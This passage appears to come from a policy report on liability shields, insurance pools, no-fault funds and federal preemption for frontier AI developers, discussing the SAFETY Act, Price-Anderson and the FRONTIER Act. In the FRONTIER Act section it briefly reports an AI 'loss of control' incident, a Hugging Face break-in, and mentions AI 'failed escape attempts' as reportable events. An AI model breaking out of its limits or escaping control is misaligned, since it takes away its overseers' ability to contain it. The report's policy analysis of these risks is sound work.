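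Congress has already tried strong liability protection in a field where losses could be enormous. It passed the SAFETY Act in 2002, when companies that made security equipment feared that liability from a terrorist attack could bankrupt them. Under the Act, the Department of Homeland Security can approve a product or service at two levels.

The lower level, designation, caps the seller's total liability at the amount of insurance the department requires. *Title 6* of the U.S. Code bars the department from requiring more insurance than a seller can reasonably buy at prices that would not distort the cost of the product. Victims get no punitive damages, and the court subtracts whatever they receive from other sources, such as their own insurance. If each of the 300 people in the water attack had $200,000 in losses and had received $150,000 from a health insurer, each could claim only $50,000,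 before the cap was applied.

The higher level, certification, adds a presumption that the seller has the "government contractor defense", which normally protects companies that build equipment to the government's specifications. Under the U.S. Code, victims can overcome this presumption only by showing fraud or willful misconduct in the information the seller gave the department. Biagini (2015), a lawyer who defends contractors, reports that the department's guidance requires victims to show a "knowing and deliberate intent to deceive the government". This makes the presumption close to immunity. If a similar law protected the developer in the water attack, the developer's failure to link accounts would be irrelevant unless it had lied about its monitoring to get the certificate.

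Sellers were slow to apply at first. Only six technologies gained protection in the program's first 16 months, according to Department of Homeland Security figures from 2006, but 68 more did in the next 14, after the department improved its procedures. After 15 years, the total had passed 1,000, according to HSToday. *Terrorism Liability Protections Available Under the SAFETY Act* (Ramish, Bolinger and Dickinson, 2026) puts the total in the thousands and says that approval also helps sellers win business. These figures show that the program attracts companies, but not whether it has made anyone safer.

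MGM Resorts made the best-known attempt to use the shield after a gunman firing from its Las Vegas hotel killed 58 people at a concert in 2017. In July 2018, MGM sued survivors, asking for a ruling that it was not liable. It relied on its security contractor's SAFETY Act approval, Courthouse News reports. But the act applies only if the Secretary of Homeland Security determines that an attack was an act of terrorism, and the Secretary had not done so.

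MGM later settled for $800 million without admitting liability. Its insurers paid $751 million and the company paid the rest, according to JURIST's *MGM Resorts reach settlement with Las Vegas shooting victims* (2020). No court decided whether the shield applied. The dispute shows the risk of letting an official decide, after a disaster, whether a special liability rule covers it.

The act can also protect a written standard. The Department of Homeland Security has approved the National Basketball Association's security rules for arenas and, in September 2025, an oil industry method for assessing security risks. The oil industry approval lasts seven years, which would be far too long for a test of frontier models.

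The argument for SAFETY Act protection is weaker for frontier AI models than for security equipment. One of the Act's criteria is a substantial likelihood that companies will not deploy a technology without protection, and AI developers already release powerful models without it. Security equipment is also meant to reduce the danger that leads to the lawsuit, whereas a model may increase it. The precedent fits AI safety tools better. For example, a start-up might reasonably refuse to sell filters that detect biological misuse if one missed request could expose it to claims for an entire epidemic.

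### Ohio's defense for data breaches

State cybersecurity laws offer a more modest version of the bargain. Since 2018, Ohio has given businesses an affirmative defense to tort claims that their poor security led to a data breach, if they created, maintained and complied with a written security program that reasonably conforms to a recognized framework, such as those published by NIST. The law takes account of a business's size and resources, so a small shop does not need the same security as a bank.

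No state body certifies that a business complies. After a breach, the business has to prove that its program met the conditions, and the victims can challenge its evidence. This avoids the problem of a lenient certifier, but the business does not know whether it is protected until a court decides. When NIST revises a framework, businesses generally have a year to comply with the new version, and frontier developers may release several generations of models in that time.

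Other states have adjusted the reward for compliance. Connecticut's 2021 law protects a compliant business only from punitive damages, so victims can still recover their losses. Utah's law, passed the same year, denies its defense to a business that knew of a specific threat and did not act on it within a reasonable time. Florida's legislature passed broader protection in 2024, but Governor Ron DeSantis vetoed it because he thought it would encourage companies to do the minimum.

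Courts have issued few if any reported rulings on the defense in Ohio's law, so it is hard to say whether the law has improved security. Data breach suits often settle, and many include contract or consumer protection claims that the defense does not cover. Ohio's legislators also attached legal protection to security frameworks that had been in wide use for years, an advantage that drafters of an AI law lack.

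### When a developer should lose protection

Any protection stronger than evidence needs exceptions, and their wording can matter as much as the choice of presumption, defense or cap.

The proposals disagree most about whether **gross negligence** should cost a developer its protection. Ball would withdraw his safe harbor from a grossly negligent developer, but the RISE Act and SB 3444 would withdraw theirs only for recklessness or deliberate wrongdoing. Suppose the developer's monitoring did link the gang's 40 accounts and raised an urgent alert, but nobody read it for three weeks. A jury could call that gross negligence. To prove recklessness, the victims would normally need evidence that managers knew alerts were going unread and ignored the danger.

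Developers worry that every victim will allege gross negligence and force them to trial anyway. A statute could require victims to state specific facts at the start, but most of those facts are in the developer's files. It would be fairer to give victims early access to the audit report and incident records, then let a judge dismiss the case if they show nothing worse than an ordinary mistake.

An AI statute should remove protection from a developer that **deceived** its checker, and should state that the court hearing the victims' case decides whether deceit occurred. From 1996, Michigan barred most lawsuits over drugs that the Food and Drug Administration had approved, unless the manufacturer had bribed officials or withheld information from the agency. In 2004, a federal appeals court ruled that victims could use these exceptions only if the agency had found wrongdoing. Victims therefore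 depended on an agency that had other priorities and little reason to announce that a company had deceived it. Michigan repealed the law in 2023.

The SAFETY Act's fraud exception covers only what a seller tells the department while it is considering the application. A frontier developer keeps changing its model after certification, so the exception should also cover false statements in later audits and updates.

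**A certificate can lapse** because of a missed form or a serious change in the product. According to the Department of Homeland Security's *FAQs*, a seller may lose protection if it significantly changes an approved technology without telling the department, or if it fails to certify that it has the required insurance. A developer that retrains its model without telling its checker should likewise lose protection for any harm connected to the new version, but a developer that pays its renewal fee two days late should keep its protection.

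The statute must also specify when the certificate has to be valid, and the date of the alleged mistake is a better test than the date of injury. If the gang got its instructions in November, the certificate expired in December and the attack took place in February, a rule based on the date of injury would leave the developer unprotected even though it was certified when its model helped the gang. That rule would also let a developer gain protection by getting certified between its mistake and the attack.

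The RISE Act is more lenient about outdated disclosures. A developer has 30 days to update its documents after it releases a new version or discovers a serious new failure, and it loses immunity only if the missing update causes a later harm. Thirty days may be reasonable for correcting a model card, but it is much too long to leave users unaware of a flaw that could kill thousands.

**Concealed incidents** require a severe penalty, but the penalty works only if honest reporting costs the developer little. Suppose protection is worth $200 million a year. A developer that reports a bypass and is suspended for six months loses $100 million. One that hides it, is found out and is suspended for two years loses $400 million. A developer that puts the chance of exposure below 25% would therefore do better to keep quiet. To avoid this, the regime should let a developer keep its protection while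 it fixes a fault it reported promptly, and withdraw protection for any harm related to a fault it hid. Victims may struggle to prove that an honest report would have prevented their injuries, so the court should presume that it would have unless the developer proves otherwise.

Developers will also hesitate to report if victims can use the reports against them. American law keeps the National Transportation Safety Board's accident reports out of damages suits, although courts admit its investigators' factual findings. An AI statute could similarly exclude a developer's incident report from evidence but let victims obtain the original logs and question the engineers.

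## Arrange who pays when the harm exceeds the developer's assets

Victims who overcome a developer's legal protection still need someone who can pay them. A statute can arrange for others to pay what the developer cannot, usually in up to four layers of funding.

| Layer | Effect on victims | Effect on care |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's own funds | Pay small claims in full, but run out in a catastrophe | Strong, because the developer saves every dollar of harm it prevents |
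| Private insurance | Pays up to the policy's limit, even if the developer is bankrupt | Good if the insurer inspects the developer and prices its risk, bad if it does neither |
| Industry pool | Adds money from other developers | Gives competitors a reason to watch each other |
| Government backstop | Can cover much larger losses, if the promise is binding | Bad unless developers pay a fee that depends on their risk |

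Each layer pays when the one before it runs out. If an insurer paid every claim in full and charged all developers the same premium, a developer would save nothing by preventing a $50 million accident, whereas it would save the full $50 million if it had to pay the first $1 billion of claims itself.

### How the Price-Anderson Act works

American utilities would not invest in nuclear power in the 1950s without a limit on their losses, and insurers would cover only $60 million per plant. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 committed the government to pay up to $500 million more and barred claims above the combined total. In 1975 Congress began replacing the government's share with money from the industry.

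The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* gives the figures as of July 2025:

1. **Primary insurance.** The owner of each site buys $500 million of private cover for harm to the public. A site with one reactor pays about $1.1 million a year for it.
2. **Retrospective premiums.** If an accident does more harm than that, the owners of all 95 covered reactors share the excess, up to about $158 million per reactor. Most of them will have had nothing to do with the accident.
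3. **A surcharge.** If a court finds that claims may exceed both sums, each owner can owe another 5%, or about $7.9 million per reactor.

The first two layers come to $15.5 billion, according to the Congressional Research Service (2025), and the surcharge raises the total to about $16.3 billion. The owners owe nothing above that, and Congress must decide whether to provide more. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a third layer covered by the government, but victims have no right to the money until Congress votes for it.

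Kierans and colleagues point out that the act caps liability at the most insurance the industry can get. The cap therefore has little to do with how much harm a reactor could cause. Since the Fukushima disaster of 2011, the plant's owner has paid more than 10 trillion yen (roughly $70 billion) in compensation, with financial support from the Japanese government. That is over four times the American total.

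Retrospective premiums don't tie up money before an accident, but they can arrive slowly. Federal rules cap them at about $24.7 million per reactor per year, so collecting the full amount would take more than six years. Some owners might not pay at all. *Nuclear Regulation*, a 2004 report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, examined reactors owned by limited liability companies, whose parent companies may not have to pay their debts. An AI developer could similarly put its riskiest model in a subsidiary with few assets, so a statute should make the parent company guarantee the payments.

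The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania is the best test of the act so far. Private insurers had $140 million of cover available and were ready to pay by the time the governor recommended that pregnant women and families with young children leave. They advanced living expenses to families who left, and later reimbursed more than 600 individuals and families for lost wages. They also settled a class action for economic loss, the kind of claim that the hotels and restaurants in the water attack would probably lose under negligence law.

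The insurers paid about $71 million, including litigation costs, which was roughly half of the available cover. They paid obvious expenses quickly but settled disputed claims very slowly, and the last lawsuit did not end until 2003. The system has never had to collect retrospective premiums, so nobody knows how well that layer would work.

### How nuclear insurance enforced safety standards

After Three Mile Island, the nuclear industry founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which inspects plants and shares good practices among them. The federal regulator also began requiring insurance for cleaning up a damaged site, and the minimum cover is now $1.06 billion. Only Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), a mutual (an insurer owned by its policyholders), offers this cover.

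According to *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024), NEIL requires its members to join INPO. An owner that left INPO would therefore lose insurance that its license requires. This gives a private standard considerable force, although no statute requires membership in INPO.

INPO usually keeps its findings confidential, but it can share them with people who have power over a plant's managers. In the 1980s, after a utility's executives ignored its warnings, INPO sent the warnings to the utility's board and the federal regulator, and the chief executive and chief operating officer lost their jobs. A separate pool, American Nuclear Insurers, covers harm to the public and sends its own engineers to inspect plants.

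Retrospective premiums give owners another reason to accept inspections of each other's plants. Suppose each reactor has a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of an accident that uses up the whole pool. The owner of one reactor then has a nearly 1% chance each year of owing $158 million for someone else's accident, an expected cost of about $1.5 million a year. Inspections that halved the risk at the other plants would save that owner about $750,000 a year.

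*Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (Trout, 2026) reports that critical safety incidents at American plants have fallen more than tenfold, and gives insurers much of the credit. But government regulation became stricter over the same period, so it is hard to tell how much insurers contributed. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which sells AI insurance, although he finished the research before he joined.

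His evidence on pricing is more specific. In the 1970s, nuclear insurers estimated about one serious incident per 400 years of reactor operation, while a government report estimated one per 20,000. American reactors had run for only a few hundred years in total when Three Mile Island failed, which fits the insurers' estimate better, though one accident is weak evidence. AI insurers can run cheap tests on a live model, which nuclear insurers could not do with a reactor, but the model may change before they learn much from its failures.

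### Should AI developers' liability have a cap?

Trout's 2024 proposal would hold frontier developers strictly liable for "Critical AI Occurrences", events that caused catastrophic losses or easily could have. Their liability would be capped, and they would have to insure against it. It would also be exclusive, so victims could not sue anyone else. Exclusivity means fewer lawsuits, which lets insurers commit more money to each developer. But it would also protect, for example, a hospital that ignored warnings about its AI agent, unless the developer could recover some of what it paid from the hospital.

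Compulsory insurance also helps when developers are racing each other. The company that most underestimates the danger is likely to move fastest, and an annual premium makes it pay based on a more cautious party's estimate of that danger.

Weil objects to using Price-Anderson as a model. He argues that regulators know how to make nuclear plants safe, so they can limit owners' liability and rely on rules to prevent accidents. For AI, he thinks no rule short of a ban on systems above some level of capability would ensure safety. He therefore wants developers or their insurers to bear the risk of the largest losses, and thinks the nuclear model makes sense only for people who care mainly about compensation.

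Trout replies that bankruptcy already limits what a developer can lose, so a liability cap well above the developer's assets, combined with compulsory insurance up to the cap, would make the developer pay for more of the risk than it does now. He also doubts that raising the cap much above, say, $200 billion would lead to more safety work, because he thinks developers would scale back their activity instead.

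His first point is correct for a developer with $5 billion in assets, which would have to buy cover for losses it could otherwise escape. It is wrong for the richest developers, because the owners of a company worth $1.5 trillion have much more than $200 billion to lose. In the earlier example of a $15 trillion accident, a $200 billion cap would cut their expected loss from $150 million a year to $20 million.

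The second point depends on whether more money can still buy more safety. Trout assumes it soon cannot, while Weil expects developers with more at stake to look for precautions that don't exist yet. Neither has direct evidence. Since the cap could remove a useful incentive, it would be safer to cap only the insurance a developer must buy and keep the developer liable, with its own assets, for harm above that amount. Insurers would still know the most they could owe.

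### Would an industry pool work for AI?

AI developers could form a mutual like NEIL. If they refused, the government could make insurers offer cover through a joint company, as Trout suggests, though he expects this would raise premiums and worsen relations. Without either, the richest developers will probably use captives, subsidiaries that insure their parent companies. A captive adds little for victims because its money comes from the company that owes them damages. It is also not independent enough to restrain its parent.

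A pool of six developers would need about $2.5 billion from each to match the $15 billion in nuclear retrospective premiums. Anthropic could easily afford that, but a catastrophic accident could leave all the members short of money at once by scaring off investors and customers across the industry just as the payments came due. Developers should therefore pay at least part of the money in advance, and the pool should keep it in assets unrelated to AI.

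Catastrophe bonds are another way to collect money in advance. Investors put money in a trust and earn high interest, but lose some or all of their money if a specified disaster happens. The money is available even if every developer is in financial trouble. According to Trout and colleagues, these bonds are expensive and supply only about 0.5% of cyber insurance cover. Investors would also need someone to estimate the risk before buying the bonds.

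### The government as insurer of last resort

Trout and colleagues think private insurers could absorb catastrophes costing up to the low tens of billions of dollars. Beyond that, only governments have enough money. Governments find it hard to refuse help after a disaster, so developers already benefit from a free, unwritten promise of government support.

Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, proposes that AI developers pay for a written government guarantee to cover harm beyond their assets. Developers above a computing threshold would pay a fee for each training run, based on its estimated risk. If experts put the chance of a $1 trillion disaster at 1 in 100,000, the fee might be $10 million. The fees the government used to charge nuclear plants depended only on a plant's maximum power, so an owner could not lower them by operating the plant more carefully.

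The estimates would come from regular surveys of experts, including the developers' own, using a method called the Bayesian Truth Serum. Each expert gives an answer and also predicts how the others will answer. An answer earns a reward if it turns out to be more common than the group predicted:

score = ln(actual share ÷ predicted share)

Suppose the experts predict that 15% of the group will call a model "high risk", and 30% do. That answer scores ln 2, or about 0.69. "Low risk" gets 70% instead of the predicted 85% and scores about −0.19. People who hold a view usually expect it to be more common than other people do, so honest answers tend to score best.

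Developers would want to understate the risk to lower their fees. To prevent this, Trout proposes ignoring a developer's answers when setting that developer's fee and making sure that most respondents are independent. This could produce honest estimates, but the experts could still agree on a wrong number.

The fees would also pay for safety research through a matching formula. Each project would receive (Σ√*c*)², where each *c* is one developer's contribution. If five developers each give $1 million, the government adds $20 million and the project receives $25 million. If one developer gives $5 million, the government adds nothing. The formula therefore favors research that helps the whole industry.

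A government backstop would pay nothing after a disaster that destroyed the government, so its fee would work only as a deterrent. For smaller disasters, how well it works depends on the size of the fee. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) compares a well-designed backstop to a tax on risk, and warns that a badly designed one creates severe moral hazard, where insured companies take more risks because others will pay.

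The American backstop for terrorism insurance has had both effects. After the September 11 attacks, insurers withdrew cover, which halted construction projects whose bank loans required it. Congress promised to share future losses, and insurers returned. But the government charges no premium in advance, and there is some evidence that this subsidy has encouraged risk-taking. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026) recommends that Congress prepare a layered backstop for AI and introduce it in stages. Trout would add an expiry date, so private insurers take over more of the risk when they can.

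### What insurers offered in 2026

Most businesses still have some AI cover by accident, because their policies never mention AI, but insurers are removing it. CSIS reports that state regulators had approved more than 80% of requests to exclude AI-related damage by April 2026, and that over 60 property and casualty insurers filed for exclusions during the year. One standard form, available since January, lets an insurer exclude harm arising from generative AI. W. R. Berkley, an American insurer, filed a broader "absolute" exclusion for policies covering company directors and professional mistakes.

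Excluding AI from ordinary insurance policies could be a first step toward dedicated AI insurance. Every ordinary American property and liability policy excludes nuclear accidents, and the policy from American Nuclear Insurers closely matches what the others exclude. But the Price-Anderson Act supplied the missing nuclear cover, and nothing comparable exists for AI. If a hospital's insurer excludes AI and the hospital buys no other policy, a patient injured by the hospital's AI agent can collect only from the hospital and the developer.

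The replacements are small. In *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026) list 26 relevant policies and exclusions, including AI liability cover of up to $25 million from Armilla and $50 million from AIUC. They relied mostly on insurers' public statements, so the policies may cover less than advertised. They found no product that covers losses hitting many insured companies at once.

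A flaw in a frontier model could cause such losses, since three developers supply over 80% of the models that businesses use. If one flaw led to full payouts on 2,000 policies of $25 million each, insurers would owe $50 billion. Trout and colleagues therefore advise insurers to exclude failures of the underlying model for now. The advice is sensible for insurers, but it leaves the most serious risk uncovered.

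Developers can't buy much more insurance. OpenAI reportedly has about $300 million of cover, according to CSIS, and Anthropic agreed to pay a $1.5 billion settlement from its own funds.

Insurers also write standards. In 1894 they helped found Underwriters Laboratories to test electrical equipment, and building codes later adopted many of its requirements. AIUC's standard, AIUC-1, changes every quarter and requires an AI agent to pass outside tests, unlike ISO 42001. But AIUC-1 is for businesses that use AI agents and has no controls for the companies that build the underlying models. A hybrid regime could borrow its frequent testing but would need a different standard for catastrophic risk.

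### How much insurance to require

Compulsory insurance can be a powerful way to restrict an activity. In 2012 the United States and its allies blocked most tankers from carrying Iranian oil by cutting off their liability insurance, which nearly all major oil ports require. Weil would use this power to make AI safer. Under his plan, a developer could deploy a potentially dangerous model only after persuading an insurer to cover it or investors to provide enough money to self-insure.

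The drafter must set the insurance requirement at a level the market can supply. If a statute demanded $10 billion of private cover today, no developer could buy it, and only those rich enough to self-insure could continue. The law could instead start near the $300 million of cover that OpenAI reportedly has and raise the amount each year as insurers gain experience. Developers could meet the rest with a deposit or through the industry pool. A captive insurer should count only if it holds money that its parent cannot take back.

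Insurers may also reduce lawsuits instead of accidents. After some cyberattacks, lawyers provided by insurers have stopped outside investigators from sharing their findings with the attacked company, because the findings could prove negligence. Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff argue that insurers are unlikely to price AI cover in a way that makes developers safer. Trout agrees this is a danger and recommends disclosure rules and clearer liability. At a minimum, a statute should bar any policy term that lets an insurer hide the cause of an accident from the developer or the regulator.

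### No-fault funds and what triggers payment

Some schemes pay victims without requiring proof that anyone was careless. *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025) calls these schemes the "net", liability the "stick" and immunity the "carrot". The best-known American example is the Vaccine Injury Compensation Program, which Ball compared with the courts. The program dates from 1986 and has paid more than $5 billion.

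The program gets its money from a flat tax of 75 cents a dose for each disease the vaccine prevents. An official table lists injuries for each vaccine, and the program presumes that the vaccine caused a listed injury if it appeared within a set time. People with other injuries must prove causation, but not fault. Claimants generally have to apply to the program before suing a manufacturer. Congress capped payments at $250,000 for a death and $250,000 for pain and suffering.

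A no-fault fund's rules on causation limit how much it pays. A separate federal program compensates injuries from COVID-19 vaccines and treatments, but it requires stronger medical evidence and an application within a year. By mid-2025, it had paid only a few dozen of more than 13,000 claims.

Officials could write a table of AI injuries after a disaster, since nobody could write a complete one in advance. For the water attack, the table might cover anyone who used the affected supply and developed a listed illness within 14 days. Victims would then not have to prove how the gang used the model. But the fund would still pay only if someone established that an AI model played a part in the attack.

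*Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) warns of disputes over what counts as an "AI incident". Trout suggests defining his critical occurrences by cost, type of technical failure, the weapon involved or the people and systems affected. But any definition can fail victims if an official must apply it after a disaster, as the SAFETY Act dispute over Las Vegas showed. Price-Anderson removes some of the industry's legal defenses only after an "extraordinary nuclear occurrence", and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission decided that Three Mile Island was not one. The terrorism backstop applies only if the Treasury secretary certifies an attack, and no secretary certified the 2013 Boston Marathon bombing.

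A two-stage trigger would reduce this problem. The fund could make emergency payments once a health agency or insurer had confirmed a set amount of harm and an expert panel had found credible evidence that a covered model was involved. The panel would have 30 days, and payments would start automatically if it missed the deadline. Emergency payments of $20,000 to each of the 300 people in the water attack would total $6 million, so a wrong decision would not be very expensive.

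Full compensation would require a finding that the model materially contributed to the harm. If investigators knew that the attackers used AI but not which developer's model, the pool could pay, with each developer contributing according to its market share. Some American courts have divided liability this way among drug companies when victims could not identify the manufacturer.

If investigators identify the model, the fund should be able to sue the developer to recover what it paid, subject to any protection the developer gets from complying with the standards. Victims would not have to wait for that lawsuit, and a careless developer would still have to pay.

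## Fit the regime to state, federal and foreign law

Suppose the water system that the gang attacked served towns in both Illinois and Indiana, and Illinois law gave certified developers full immunity. Half of the 300 people who fell ill live in Indiana and sue there. An Indiana court would probably apply Indiana law, because the injuries happened in that state, so the developer could still owe those victims $30 million.

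The Constitution requires states to honor each other's court judgments but leaves them much freer to disregard each other's statutes. In *Franchise Tax Board v. Hyatt* (2003), the Supreme Court let a Nevada court ignore a California statute that gave California's tax agency immunity. The Court later barred most suits against one state in another state's courts, but that rule doesn't protect private companies.

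A developer usually sells the same model everywhere, so if California makes the developer improve the model's safeguards, people in Indiana benefit too. One state's safety duties can therefore raise the standard for the whole country, but its liability shield can't protect developers from lawsuits in the other 49 states. This makes any bargain a state offers developers less attractive, and only Congress can offer a shield that works nationwide.

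### Three clauses that divide power

Preemption is the displacement of state law by federal law. The sample clauses in this table are illustrations.

| Clause | Effect | Sample |
|---|---|---|
| Express preemption | Displaces state law on a named subject | "No state may require an AI developer to publish the results of safety tests." |
| Floor preemption | Displaces state law only where it is weaker than federal law | "This Act displaces a state law on safety testing only if that law protects the public less than this Act does." |
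| Savings clause | Protects certain state laws from displacement | "Nothing in this Act limits a person's right to recover damages under state law." |

The federal minimum wage is a floor. If a state sets a higher one, employers there must pay it.

An express preemption clause can block tort claims without mentioning them. Federal law bars states from adding safety "requirements" for certain medical devices. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that this provision blocked many injury claims over devices that had passed the government's strictest review, because a duty under tort law counts as a requirement.

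A savings clause may not preserve the claims either. Under the federal auto safety law, meeting a safety standard did not excuse a company from liability under common law, the rules developed by judges. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), the Court still rejected a claim that a 1987 Honda should have had an airbag. It reasoned that the claim conflicted with the government's decision to let manufacturers choose among several safety devices. A drafter who wants victims to keep their claims should therefore name tort claims in the clause and state that they do not conflict with the federal standard.

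This wording mattered in 2025, when Congress considered a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Ten Years of Total Immunity* argued that the language was broad enough to block lawsuits by people injured by AI systems and by the families of those killed. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium, but Hung (2026), in *State Autonomy in AI Governance*, sees continuing pressure to centralize authority.

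Industry's main argument for preemption is the cost of following many different laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that the trade group counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025, of which 131 became law. The group estimates that preemption would benefit the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035, mostly because faster AI adoption would raise tax revenue. That estimate depends on the group's assumptions, and it is weak evidence about the effects of a narrow law covering a handful of frontier developers.

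The Trump administration has also tried to override state laws without a statute. An executive order in December 2025 created a Justice Department task force to challenge them in court. Alan Butler, who runs the privacy group EPIC, argues that the president has no authority to eliminate state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). A developer could not safely rely on an executive order for protection from state laws, since a court or the next president might remove that protection.

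### The FRONTIER Act

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It would have displaced state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three year preemption of state laws* (2026). In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed, but thought its sweeping preemption would make it do more harm than good.

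Obernolte and Trahan then split the draft into 11 bills. They introduced the part on catastrophic risk, the FRONTIER Act, on July 23. After they narrowed its preemption, Bullock called it "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced, in any jurisdiction," according to Capitol Releases.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sets three levels of duty. Revenue and spending cover the previous 36 months, and each level includes the duties of the levels above it in the table.

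| Level | Developers | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Those that train a model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a report on each new model and report serious incidents within 72 hours |
| Large | Those that also have revenue above $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion | Publish and follow a safety plan, and hire an outside auditor every year to check compliance with it |
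| Very large | Those that also have revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion | Hire a federally licensed IVO to assess, at least every six months, whether the safeguards are adequate |

As under California's revenue test, a well-funded new laboratory would escape the audits until it had revenue. Officials could raise the thresholds but not lower them, even if dangerous models became cheaper to train.

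The bill's definitions fit the incidents of 2026 better than those in California's SB 53. A loss of control counts as an incident even if nobody is hurt, so OpenAI would have had to report the Hugging Face break-in. The bill also covers help with making cyber weapons, even when a person directs the attack, so it might cover the water attack if more than 50 people were seriously injured.

IVOs would judge whether a developer's safeguards kept a model's catastrophic risk below its expected benefits, as well as whether the developer had followed its own plan. But a very dangerous model could pass this test. Suppose a model brings society $50 billion a year and has a 1 in 100 chance each year of causing a $1 trillion catastrophe. The expected harm is $10 billion a year, so the model passes. It would pass even if the developer had refused to spend $1 million on a safeguard that would halve the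 risk. A court applying negligence law could hold the developer liable for omitting that safeguard, which is a good reason to preserve tort claims alongside the bill.

Section 9(b) stops states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits or incident reporting. *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026) names the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois as the section's targets. No clause in the legislation mentions tort claims against developers, but a savings clause protects generally applicable laws that do not target AI developers, and ordinary negligence law fits that description.

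The people harmed in the water attack could therefore probably still sue over careless account monitoring. A claim that the developer should have warned water companies about alarming test results would be weaker. The developer would reply that such a duty concerns transparency, which only Congress may regulate. The savings clause should defeat that argument, because businesses of every kind can have a duty to warn, but *Geier* shows why a drafter should say explicitly that such claims survive.

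A state could probably keep most of a hybrid regime under this version of the bill. A safe harbor imposes no obligations, compulsory insurance is not one of the three subjects, and a strict liability statute would require damages rather than disclosures or audits. The state could also require particular safeguards, but it could not require an outside auditor to check them, so it would have to base any legal protection on the federal assessments.

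The bill does make an IVO immune from lawsuits if a catastrophic risk materializes from a model it assessed, unless its willful misconduct killed or seriously injured someone. Victims would have to prove that misconduct by clear and convincing evidence, and an IVO that had followed the rules could not be guilty of it. So victims could not collect from an IVO that had carelessly tested the developer's monitoring with only single accounts.

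One argument for this immunity is that an IVO with $20 million in assets could never pay for a catastrophe and might refuse the work without protection. But immunity leaves the government to discipline IVOs. The bill requires officials to revoke an IVO's license if models the IVO verified turn out to have inadequate safeguards, unless the IVO had identified the problem and the developer had failed to fix it. A drafter could keep more pressure on IVOs by replacing immunity with liability capped at the amount of insurance they can buy.

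On November 19, Trahan released a new summary that changes section 9(b) to floor preemption, so state laws that protect the public more than the federal act would survive. Broadband Breakfast reported ten days later that she had not released the full text.

It will often be hard to say which law is more protective. Suppose a state gives developers ten days to report incidents but includes failed escape attempts, while the federal act gives them 72 hours but covers only actual losses of control. The state law is weaker on timing but stronger on coverage. If courts compared whole statutes, they might strike down the state's broader coverage along with its longer deadline. Comparing individual duties would be better, because developers would then have to report actual losses of control within 72 hours and failed escape attempts within ten days.

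A federal floor for safety duties would not necessarily stop a state from protecting developers from lawsuits. Illinois could pass a liability shield like SB 3444 and still comply with every federal rule on audits and reports. To guarantee victims a minimum right to sue, Congress would also have to set a floor for liability.

### Anthropic's draft

The AEGIS Act, which Anthropic circulated privately, would also require outside evaluation. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, evaluators would register with the Commerce Department, and developers could pay them as long as the payment did not depend on the result. An evaluator that found an imminent danger would have 72 hours to tell the department.

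The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a dangerous model immediately, and the developer could challenge the order afterward. Anthropic's draft would require the department to persuade a federal judge in Washington before suspending a model. Both proposals cover models that a developer uses only internally.

Baker Botts says the draft would override some state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, much the same subjects as in section 9(b). In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, thezvi quotes Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, defending the draft. Cimino says that preemption should be "narrow, even scalpel-like", that the draft "preserves the role of state common law on liability", and that the risk threshold for blocking a model does not excuse developers from liability.

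This is a clearer commitment on tort claims than anything in the FRONTIER Act. But it refers to common law, so it doesn't settle whether a state could pass a new statute making frontier developers strictly liable. Cimino also offers nuclear safety and high-risk medical devices as examples of federal preemption, but these had very different effects on victims. In *Silkwood v. Kerr-McGee* (1984), the Supreme Court ruled that federal control of nuclear safety did not bar punitive damages under state law. In *Riegel*, it ruled that federal law did bar state tort claims over a federally approved medical device. The final wording would decide which approach applied to AI.

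Critics make several objections:

- **The federal standard is too weak to justify displacing state law.** Anthropic itself wrote in June that states should keep full authority "absent a strong federal law". Bullock called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, and thezvi agrees that it is weaker overall.
- **The government would act too slowly.** thezvi thinks it should halt a dangerous model first and argue about it later, since some mistakes with frontier AI cannot be undone.
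- **Developers would choose their own evaluators**, who might also be the government's only source of information from inside the laboratory.
- **The thresholds are too high**, since even the Hugging Face break-in fell far below them.

Cimino replies that the power to halt a model needs safeguards against abuse, and that a judge can act quickly in an emergency, as in urgent workplace safety cases. In those cases, a judge can issue a temporary order before hearing from the employer. If the final bill allowed the same for AI, requiring a judge's order would cause little delay, and the amount of evidence the judge needed would matter more.

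In June, export restrictions forced Anthropic to suspend two models for nearly three weeks. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block* reports that the draft would stop every other federal agency from suspending a model, although Cimino says it leaves export controls and other national security powers in place. He also says Anthropic is working on stricter incident reporting and ways to prevent "evaluator shopping", and will clarify that states keep a role in setting standards for evaluators.

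### After the midterm elections

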